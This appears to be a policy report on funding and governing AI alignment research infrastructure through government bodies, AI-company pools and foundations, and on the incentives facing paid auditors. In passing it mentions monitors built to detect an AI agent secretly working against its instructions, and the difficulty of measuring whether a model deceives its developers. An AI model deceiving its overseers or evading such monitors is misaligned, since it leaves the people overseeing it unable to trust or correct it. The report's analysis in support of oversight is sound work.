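The smaller Challenge Fund has the same drawback. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that the fund has £5 million and gives each project at most £200,000. Universities and non-profits outside Britain may apply, but AISI asks for research that wouldn't happen without its money. An evaluator or forum that another donor already supports would struggle to show this until that donor had announced its exit.

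### The US centre

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it by executive action in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would establish it in law. The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June 2026, with most of the legislative process still to come (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

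Congress's instructions for fiscal 2026 give NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. "Up to" $10 million of that can go through CAISI, so CAISI has no guaranteed minimum.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presents the White House's 2027 request to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The same request would cut NIST's total budget from $1,184 million, excluding projects requested by individual members of Congress, to $854 million. House appropriators reversed much of that cut but gave NIST's laboratories slightly less than the president had requested. Expanding CAISI could therefore leave less money for other laboratory work.

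The new fiscal year began on 1 October, but in November Congress still had to settle its overall spending levels, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. When this happens, agencies usually spend at the previous year's rate under a stopgap law, so CAISI's increase will probably have to wait.

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers and helps industry write voluntary standards. Its parent agency, NIST, can fund outside organizations and spends $37 million a year on Manufacturing USA, which supports outside institutes. CAISI itself may not be able to afford such funding, since the $2 million that Lightcone wanted from donors for 2026 would take a fifth of CAISI's allocation.

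### The EU office

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. According to the European Commission, the AI Act lets the office evaluate general-purpose models, demand information from their developers and impose penalties. Because the office is a directorate of the Commission, it has no budget separate from the Commission's.

The European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, which together enforce the AI Act, had 71 people in August (Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*).

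The European Commission hopes to add about 40 contract posts to its AI Office during 2027, depending on that year's budget. According to its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), contracts last one year and can be extended to a total of six. Applicants need EU citizenship, two EU languages and a pass in the Commission's standard selection test. Many experienced alignment researchers are American or British, so the citizenship rule alone excludes a large part of the field.

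The office builds its own tests and can buy outside help by tender. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of work on risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. It could become a steady customer of an independent evaluator. Owning an evaluator would be more awkward, and researchers might hesitate to post half-finished ideas on a forum run by an agency that can fine their employers.

### NSF and access to model internals

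Congress created NSF in 1950, and its founding law forbids it to operate laboratories itself. NSF instead pays universities and other bodies to run facilities such as the Rubin Observatory. Its budget for fiscal 2026 is about $8.75 billion.

NSF's main contribution to alignment infrastructure is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), for which it announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University on 2 May 2024. A language model answers a question by passing long lists of numbers through many layers of calculation. Researchers who want to know why it gave that answer need to read those numbers, and often to change some of them and see what happens. Companies that sell access to models usually show only the final text, and running the largest models that developers publish in full takes more hardware than most university departments own.

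HigherGov's *2408455 Cooperative Agreement*, a copy of the award record, describes how NDIF addresses this. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which calculations to record or alter. NDIF runs it on shared machines that already hold the model, so many researchers can use one copy at the same time. The computing partner is DeltaAI, a cluster at the University of Illinois, and a network of 63 universities and colleges helps with training. NDIF can only offer open models, so researchers can't use it to examine the internals of models that OpenAI or Anthropic keep private.

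NSF's $9 million award for NDIF runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, an average of $2.25 million a year. By August 2025 NSF had committed $6.2 million, about two-thirds of the announced total, and the record lists no other funder. To sustain NDIF at the same level after the award ends, NSF or another funder will have to provide a similar sum each year.

NSF sometimes pays to move pilot infrastructure into national operation. OpenGrants records a $9 million NSF award to the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, to do this for a data network. In July 2026, NSF announced $83 million for shared data systems, including one that a Wisconsin research institute will lead (CHTC, 2026). NDIF would be a natural candidate for a similar award, though it would have to compete for it.

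### How the four bodies score

| Test | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office | NSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mandate | Partly met: ministers set its remit | Partly met: it began by executive action | Met for regulation, less clearly for research tools | Met for research in general |
| Recurring budget | Met: plans run to 2029–30 | Partly met: small, and Congress sets it yearly | Partly met: new posts depend on the 2027 budget | Partly met: NSF's own budget recurs, but its awards end |
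| Permanent posts | Partly met: for its own staff, but not for grantees | Partly met: for its own staff, but not for grantees | Partly met: new contracts end after six years at most | Not met: awards pay for the staff |
| Authority to fill posts | Met | Not met for its director | Partly met: strict eligibility rules | Met: the university hires |

These scores are rough, but they distinguish AISI from NSF, the two bodies that fund outside work most readily. A resource that AISI ran with its own employees, as it runs Inspect, would have reasonably secure staff. One that NSF funded at a university could still hire freely but would face a new deadline every few years. The EU office has legal power the others lack, and CAISI is currently the weakest candidate of the four.

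### Seven months to a first grant

The Alignment Project made its first awards 205 days after its launch. That is fairly quick for a government that had to invite applications, have experts review them and sign contracts in several countries, but AI systems changed a good deal in the meantime.

METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures this by estimating the longest task a model can complete with 50% success, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months at a stricter 80% success threshold. Over 205 days, the task length would grow about threefold at AISI's rate and almost fivefold at METR's.

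| Programme | Announcement | Result | Wait | Growth in task length at AISI's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | AISI's own launch, 2 November 2023 | Public release, 10 May 2024 | 6 months | Almost 3 times |
| Alignment Project | Launch, 30 July 2025 | First grants, 20 February 2026 | 7 months | 3 times |
| EU AI Office staffing | Plan for over 140 staff from 16 June 2024 | Commission confirms over 140 in 2026 | About 2 years | About 50 times |

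The wait for Inspect is only a rough guide, because AISI announced a new institute in 2023, not a particular piece of software. The EU figure is even rougher, since the office may have passed 140 staff some time before the Commission confirmed it. But hiring clearly fell behind the plan. Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reports that in May 2024 the Commission said the office would have that many people when it started work in June. More than a year after that launch date, the office was still short of the target by some counts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put its staff at just over 125, with another 35 people to recruit by the end of the year.

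NDIF doesn't fit in the table. NSF announced it a day after the award began, so all the waiting happened earlier, while the applicants prepared their proposal and NSF reviewed it.

A delay of seven months does little harm to mathematical research on alignment, but it could ruin a project to test a particular model, which may no longer be in use when the money arrives. For shared infrastructure, the main problem is paying salaries during the wait. A resource that costs $1 million a year would need about $560,000 in bridge funding to cover a wait as long as that of the first Alignment Project grantees, or $2 million to cover the time the EU office took to reach its planned size.

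Private funders aren't always faster than government bodies. Lightcone Commons allowed about three months from launch to its first recommendations, but Coefficient Giving has left established groups waiting because nobody was free to review their renewals.

### New names and new missions

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research, in July 2025. Five months earlier, the government had changed the institute's name from AI Safety Institute, which many people saw as a retreat from alignment.

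The change was greater in the United States. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, complaining of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. By March 2026, CAISI's focus areas were the spread of AI through the American economy, foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST (2026)). Secure deployment may overlap with alignment, but none of these areas clearly obliges CAISI to maintain an alignment resource.

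In April 2026 the government hired a director for CAISI and fired them within days. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been filling in since. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

CAISI also has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, adds that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who wouldn't give their names. The vacancy at the top and the missing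 reports are better established, and either would be enough to worry a donor considering handing over an evaluator.

On the day of that order, executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary commitment to monitor the capabilities and alignment of new models, commission independent outside assessments and have a board committee follow up on the findings. The accord may bring independent evaluators more work, but the companies would choose and pay for the assessments, and the administration hasn't said how it will check that they take place.

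More could change soon, because a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, has 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI (TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*). It would make little sense for a donor to negotiate a permanent handoff to CAISI before seeing those recommendations.

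NSF dismissed 168 employees, about a tenth of its staff, in February 2025 and took roughly half of them back within weeks. Its director resigned in April. The White House then proposed cutting its budget by more than half for fiscal 2026, but Congress largely refused.

Individual awards had less protection. HigherGov lists another NSF agreement with Northeastern that was to run until July 2026 but ended on 2 May 2025, after NSF had committed $8.95 million. It appears on a list of terminations by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group. NDIF continued, but the example shows that funding can stop before an award's official end date.

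### Inside or outside government

The argument from legitimacy is that people who answer to the public should make decisions about dangerous technology. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could make policy in the public's interest. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, presents AISI as the watchdog that American technology leaders say they want. The trade body techUK, which had lobbied for AISI's new funding, calls the institute one of Britain's "most credible contributions to the international AI ecosystem" (*Budget Bytes*, 2026). AI companies would benefit from a trusted public tester, so their support doesn't prove that it would be strict.

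Public bodies can also learn things that outsiders can't. CAISI works with the intelligence agencies and the departments of Defense and Energy, whose staff know which details of a weapon are secret. A private evaluator that tests whether a model could help build a biological weapon may not be allowed to know what a correct answer looks like. This access is probably the best reason to put some evaluation inside government.

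More public funding has supporters in both American parties. U.S. House members (2026) asked appropriators to fully fund NIST's AI work, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop (2026)), and OpenAI has made a similar request. NDIF is the best example of the benefits of scale, since few universities could assemble its hardware alone. For other infrastructure, the argument that government can provide greater scale is weak for now, because AISI and CAISI together spend less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving planned to spend.

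Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear political control. Officials could soften or withhold a public evaluator's findings if they embarrass a company or a president. Others in the same story think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, but more influence and money would be of little help to researchers who had relied on the published reports.

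Secrecy is harder to avoid than interference because it comes with the access that makes a public evaluator useful. Even an honest agency can't publish a test built on classified information, so university researchers can't check the results or improve the test. Keeping a separate evaluator outside government would preserve some public evidence. Senator Ted Budd seems to favour such a combination. In a letter about CAISI, he argued for using both public and private sector capacity to evaluate advanced models (Budd, 2026).

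Hiring is the most practical objection, though it is a bigger problem for some agencies than others. AISI has recruited well, while the EU office took about two years to reach the size it had planned for its first day. A foundation can partly avoid the problem by having the agency fund the existing organisation, which keeps its staff, as NSF does with Northeastern. The agency then has less control, and the staff's jobs are still at risk when the award ends.

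The evidence so far suggests that the agencies would be better customers and part-funders than owners. The main exception is Inspect, which AISI built itself. No government has yet taken over an alignment resource that donors started, so nobody knows how the staff or users would react.

### Several governments at once

A donor that fears one government's politics could ask several governments to share the cost. Suppose each of four governments pays a quarter and has a 10% chance of leaving in any given year. Over five years, each has a 41% chance of leaving, so a resource with only one such funder has a 41% chance of losing all its funding. With four, that chance falls below 3%, and the resource has an 81% chance of keeping at least half of its budget.

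But the resource now has an 88% chance of losing at least one payer, so it would need a reserve to absorb the loss or an agreement that the remaining governments raise their shares. The calculation also assumes that governments leave independently. Having several funders would protect the resource less if American withdrawal made others doubt the project, or if a recession hit all four.

The Alignment Project is a small working example, with British and Canadian public bodies contributing alongside companies and a philanthropy. But AISI still runs it, so the fund would be at risk if Britain closed the institute, even if Canada wanted to continue.

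An organisation outside all the contributing governments would reduce that risk. The crop research centres worked this way, with their own boards and the power to hire scientists. Each government would have to agree its share before the donor left. Otherwise it could wait for the others to pay, as UNESCO's members did when none of them answered the appeal for OBIS in 2012.

Shared funding is easiest for infrastructure that every government can see and use, such as Inspect or NDIF. It is much harder for an evaluator that handles unreleased models or classified tests. Governments that trust one another enough to share intelligence might share such an evaluator, but each additional government adds its own security rules and increases the risk of a leak.

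## AI companies and their donors as successors

Secrecy makes it hard for several governments to share an evaluator, but an AI company already holds its own unreleased models and decides who may see them. The companies also have far more money than the public institutes. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that Anthropic had gone public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. The annual cost of a $1 million resource would be less than a millionth of that.

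Company money can reach a resource in three ways. Several companies can pay fees into a pool, one company can pay an evaluator to test its models, or a foundation or employee who owns company shares can donate some of the proceeds. In all three cases, the funders have a stake in the research findings.

### Six members and a $12 million fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum publishes guidance on testing and securing advanced models. Since March 2025, its members have also had an agreement to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, a benefit that only members receive.

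The Frontier Model Forum collected $2.0 million in membership dues in the year to June 2024, according to a copy of its tax return on Siviq. That would be $500,000 from each of its four founders if they paid equally. The forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports revenue of $3 million for the next year, which is consistent with six members paying the same amount. According to the forum's *Membership* page, a new member has to show that its safety reviews can delay a release and promise at least three years of financial support.

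Free riding should be a minor problem in a group this small and rich. Six companies sharing a $1 million resource would pay about $167,000 each, and each would notice if another dropped out. Whether they want the resource matters more. Each voting member appoints one director, so the companies would make that decision, and a forum where researchers criticise them probably wouldn't be their first choice.

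The AI Safety Fund is the closest the companies have come to funding alignment research together. The forum's four founding companies helped set it up in October 2023, and it raised $12 million from them, three foundations and Jaan Tallinn. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and just over $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. At most $2.8 million is left, which the forum plans to spend on narrowly defined research projects.

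Some of the grants were project grants that paid for shared tools. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote 322 questions that test whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Another grantee wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. Apollo Research, the independent evaluator, received money to build monitors that detect when an AI agent is secretly working against its instructions.

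The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, administered the fund's first round independently, but in June 2025 it announced that it was closing, and the forum took over. The forum's directors work for its members, so applicants now ask for money from a body run by the companies they may want to test. There is no sign that this skewed the second round. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* dates that round's calls for proposals to late 2024, about a year before the awards, and Meridian's closure may explain part of the delay.

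### Software the companies already use

Companies pay more readily for software that their products depend on. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, which houses open-source projects, looks after protocols and tools for AI agents, including one that Anthropic developed to connect models to other software. Its membership grew from 146 organisations in February 2026 to 305 in October, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026) and the foundation's own announcements. In less than a year, it had attracted more members than arXiv, which has 270.

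Members join at different levels, such as Gold, Silver and Associate. The Royal Bank of Canada and the Gates Foundation were among the Gold members that joined in the autumn. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) says members can directly shape new standards. A bank that builds its systems on a protocol has good reason to want a say in how the protocol changes. The chair of the governing board works for Amazon Web Services.

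A project can move into this kind of body after someone else has built it. In October 2025, the PyTorch Foundation (2026), which also belongs to the Linux Foundation, took over Ray, a tool the company Anyscale had developed for spreading calculations over many computers. Ray got a neutral home and, unlike arXiv, did not have to set up a new legal body.

Inspect and Neuronpedia could plausibly follow, since AI companies have uses for both. But a neutral home doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay the programmers. In many open-source projects, companies lend engineers, who work on what their employers need. A feature that helps a company ship an agent would then get more attention than one that helps a university student study the internals of an old model.

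### The OpenAI Foundation's 26%

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, received 26% of the company in the restructuring of October 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion (OpenAI's *Our structure*). It will get more shares as the company's value grows (Digital Watch's *OpenAI Foundation to fund global health and AI safety projects*). At a 4% real return, a forum that costs $1 million a year would need an endowment of $25 million, or about 0.02% of the original stake.

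The OpenAI Foundation's first grants had little to do with alignment. Fortune (2026) reports that it gave $40.5 million to community non-profits in December 2025, for purposes such as AI literacy and economic opportunity. In March 2026 the foundation announced that it would spend at least $1 billion within a year. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* describes this as an early part of a $25 billion commitment. The money covers disease research, jobs, communities and "AI resilience". Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the resilience work, which includes support for independent testing, safety standards and basic safety research. By August 2026 the foundation had reported about $130 million in grants for all causes.

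The foundation could therefore fund most of the resources in this field, but it isn't independent of the company. When OpenAI restructured, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and one more was due to leave that board within a year. The foundation also has a financial stake in the company. If a damaging evaluation lowered OpenAI's share value by 1%, the foundation would lose $1.3 billion, more than its minimum giving for the year. These ties don't mean that Zaremba's team would punish a critical grantee, but the grantee and anyone reading its reports would know about them.

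The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is also concentrated in a single company, as the FTX Future Fund's was. OpenAI is a far more substantial business than FTX turned out to be, but a fall in AI share prices would shrink the foundation's assets just when its grantees' other donors were losing money.

Employees are the other source of gifts. If Anthropic's current and former staff gave away shares equal to 0.1% of the company at its $1.3 trillion valuation, they would give $1.3 billion, more than Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI in 2026. Many of them care about alignment, and they may know the field better than a foundation's programme officers. But most will also want the company's share price to rise, at least until they have sold their shares.

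### What METR and Apollo accept

METR, the non-profit evaluator, has the clearest policy. Its website states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations made by their employees or at their direction. Anthropic's staff therefore can't fund it directly. METR is funded by foundations, individuals, pooled funds, the UK AI Security Institute, and a small contract with the EU AI Office.

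METR does accept help in kind. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free "tokens" (credits for running them). METR calls the free tokens significant and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. It would have to raise more money if the companies stopped providing them.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR is unusually open about depending on good relationships with companies and about how this affected its design of the exercise. It offered the companies a "silent exit option", presumably a chance to withdraw without METR announcing it. METR showed them a draft a week before publication, to notify them rather than to seek their approval, and made minor edits after their comments. It also removed some interesting supporting details without marking every removal in the text.

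Apollo doesn't appear to have a public rule on payment as strict as METR's. It has taken a grant from the AI Safety Fund, and some of that fund's money came from companies whose models Apollo tests. It also has investors, who will want it to earn revenue. Apollo Research (2026) describes evaluators' access to models before release as voluntary on the companies' part.

An evaluator that turns down company money may end up with very few donors. Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress and runs benchmarks, relies mainly on donations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. METR has more diverse funding, perhaps because it is so well known.

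### When the company pays for its own test

Suppose an evaluator earns a fee *F* from a company each year, and an unfavourable report would lower the chance of renewal by *d*. If it softens the report, somebody may find out with probability *b*, which would cost it *L* in lost business and reputation. An evaluator that considered only its own interest would report honestly if

*d* × *F* ≤ *b* × *L*

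If the fee is $2 million and honesty lowers the chance of renewal by 40 percentage points, honesty costs $800,000 on average. With a 5% chance of being found out, honesty is financially worthwhile only if exposure would cost at least $16 million. With a 20% chance, that threshold falls to $4 million.

Refusing fees removes only part of the problem, because an evaluator can also lose access. METR could replace *F* with the value of seeing next year's models, and the calculation would look much the same. Most evaluators care about the truth and wouldn't invent a result, so the pressure is more likely to affect smaller choices, such as which tests to run, how long to keep trying to make a model misbehave, and whether to call a result "concerning" or "notable".

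### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in India. Since the 1990s, the state of Gujarat had required many polluting plants to have a yearly audit by a private firm. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, and the auditor's report went to the state pollution regulator.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The control plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the treatment plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called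 a back-check. In the second year, the treatment plants' auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. But independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied.

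Pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group, with the largest cuts at the plants that had polluted most. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully in the treatment group, so the improvement came mainly from the incentives, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Random assignment and central payment reduced *d* in the formula almost to zero, because a plant could no longer drop an auditor it disliked. The back-checks raised *b*. Duflo and colleagues made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how well central payment would work without back-checks.

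### From chimneys to models

The finding about who chooses and pays auditors should also apply to AI evaluators. Gujarat's auditors were legally independent too, and many still wrote what their clients wanted. AI evaluators are probably more idealistic on average, but a field expected to grow quickly shouldn't rely on that. The companies could pay into a pool and let an outside board assign the evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum couldn't be that board in its present form, because its directors work for the companies.

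Random assignment is much harder when there are few evaluators. Suppose eight companies each need a yearly audit and only three teams can do the work. A regulator could hardly expel a bad team, because the other two could not take on its audits. The other two teams would also have to do the back-checks, and might go easy on a team that would soon be checking them. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, writes that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for staff, so the number of teams may not grow quickly even with funding.

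A deeper problem is that nobody has an agreed measure of the risk that a model will deceive its developers. An engineer can put a second probe into the same chimney and compare the soot with a legal limit. Apollo also points out that AI agents are non-deterministic, so they can act differently when given the same task twice. A different result from a back-check therefore doesn't prove that the first evaluator cheated.

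Some parts of an evaluation are still easy to check. A second team could rerun a random sample of tests from the logs that Inspect keeps and look for differences too large to be due to chance. It could also confirm that a company ran every test it had promised before a release. These checks would require the company to keep the tested version of the model available for some months.

The fall in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce with AI companies. Plants had reason to expect penalties once the regulator saw honest figures, but a company that reads an honest evaluation of its model doesn't have to act on it unless a law, a customer or an insurer requires it to.

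### Illinois and California create a market

A law can turn AI companies into paying customers of independent auditors. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, applies most of its requirements to "large frontier developers", which train the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York don't require this.

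The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. The auditor needs demonstrated technical expertise (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither side may have a financial interest in the other apart from the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The developer also has to give the auditor access to the material it reasonably needs, so a company can no longer refuse every evaluator, though it can still turn down a particular one.

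| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat experiment | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| Second team repeats some of the work | No | Yes | Apparently not required |
| Who sees the report | The regulator | The regulator | Two state bodies and the public, with redactions |

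On the first two rows, Illinois has chosen the system that failed in Gujarat. Its publication rules may partly make up for this. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which must describe the audit's methods and the auditors' conflicts of interest. Other researchers can then criticise a weak audit, but they can't repeat it, and the redactions may cover the parts they most want to see.

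Industry objected that nobody knows what a qualified AI auditor is. One legislator said in committee that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from doing the job. After requests from several parties, including Anthropic, later amendments specified who could do it. The amendments also moved the start from 2027 to 2028. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that TechNet, a lobby group, still complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. TechNet is right that the standards don't exist yet, though its members would also rather not be audited.

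On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with rules on independence and transparency. CIO Dive reports that at the same time he signed SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. A registry makes it easier to find an auditor, but it doesn't oblige a company to hire one. That could change, because Hashim and colleagues report that California proposed independent monitors inside AI laboratories in November.

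The companies have also promised some access voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to it. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). METR has since published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October. These promises give evaluators access but don't by themselves pay their salaries, and a company can withdraw a promise more easily than it can get a law repealed.

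### What audit fees would pay for

If eight developers come under the Illinois law and each pays $2 million a year for its audit, the $16 million total would employ 40 people at $400,000 each, including computing and overheads. That is about the size of Apollo. The law might therefore support one or two specialist organisations, or part of several, but not before 2028. A foundation that wants an evaluator to rely on these fees should expect to keep funding it through at least 2027.

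The money may not go to the evaluators that foundations have been supporting. An accounting firm could hire a few AI specialists and offer a cheaper audit that fits the legal requirements closely. METR would have to change its policy before accepting a fee from a developer. It does take government contracts, so a system in which the state collected the fees and hired the auditors would probably suit it better. Apollo, which has investors, has more reason to compete for the work as the law stands. It may first need to know whether free tokens, or a grant from a fund that developers paid into, count as a financial interest.

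Even a well-funded auditor might do little of the research that makes evaluators useful to the field. Under the law, auditors check whether a developer followed its own safety framework. A company could pass with a weak framework, and checking its records doesn't produce new ways to detect deception. Evaluators could spend some of their fee income on research, unless competitors that did no research undercut their prices.

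Audit fees would help Inspect and similar software indirectly, because auditors need it and could lend programmers or pay for membership. The fees would probably also pay for secure computers, but other researchers couldn't use these because they would hold confidential models. Training programmes could charge auditors for recruiting their graduates, though an auditor can instead wait for someone else to train people and then offer them a higher salary.

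Fees would not fund LessWrong, tools such as Neuronpedia for examining open models, or most basic research. Auditors may well use ideas that researchers first posted on LessWrong, but they can read it for free. A legislature could add a levy to each audit and spend it on shared resources, though lawmakers would have to justify charging for safety audits to fund an internet forum. A 5% levy on the $16 million market would raise $800,000 a year, less than LessWrong alone costs.
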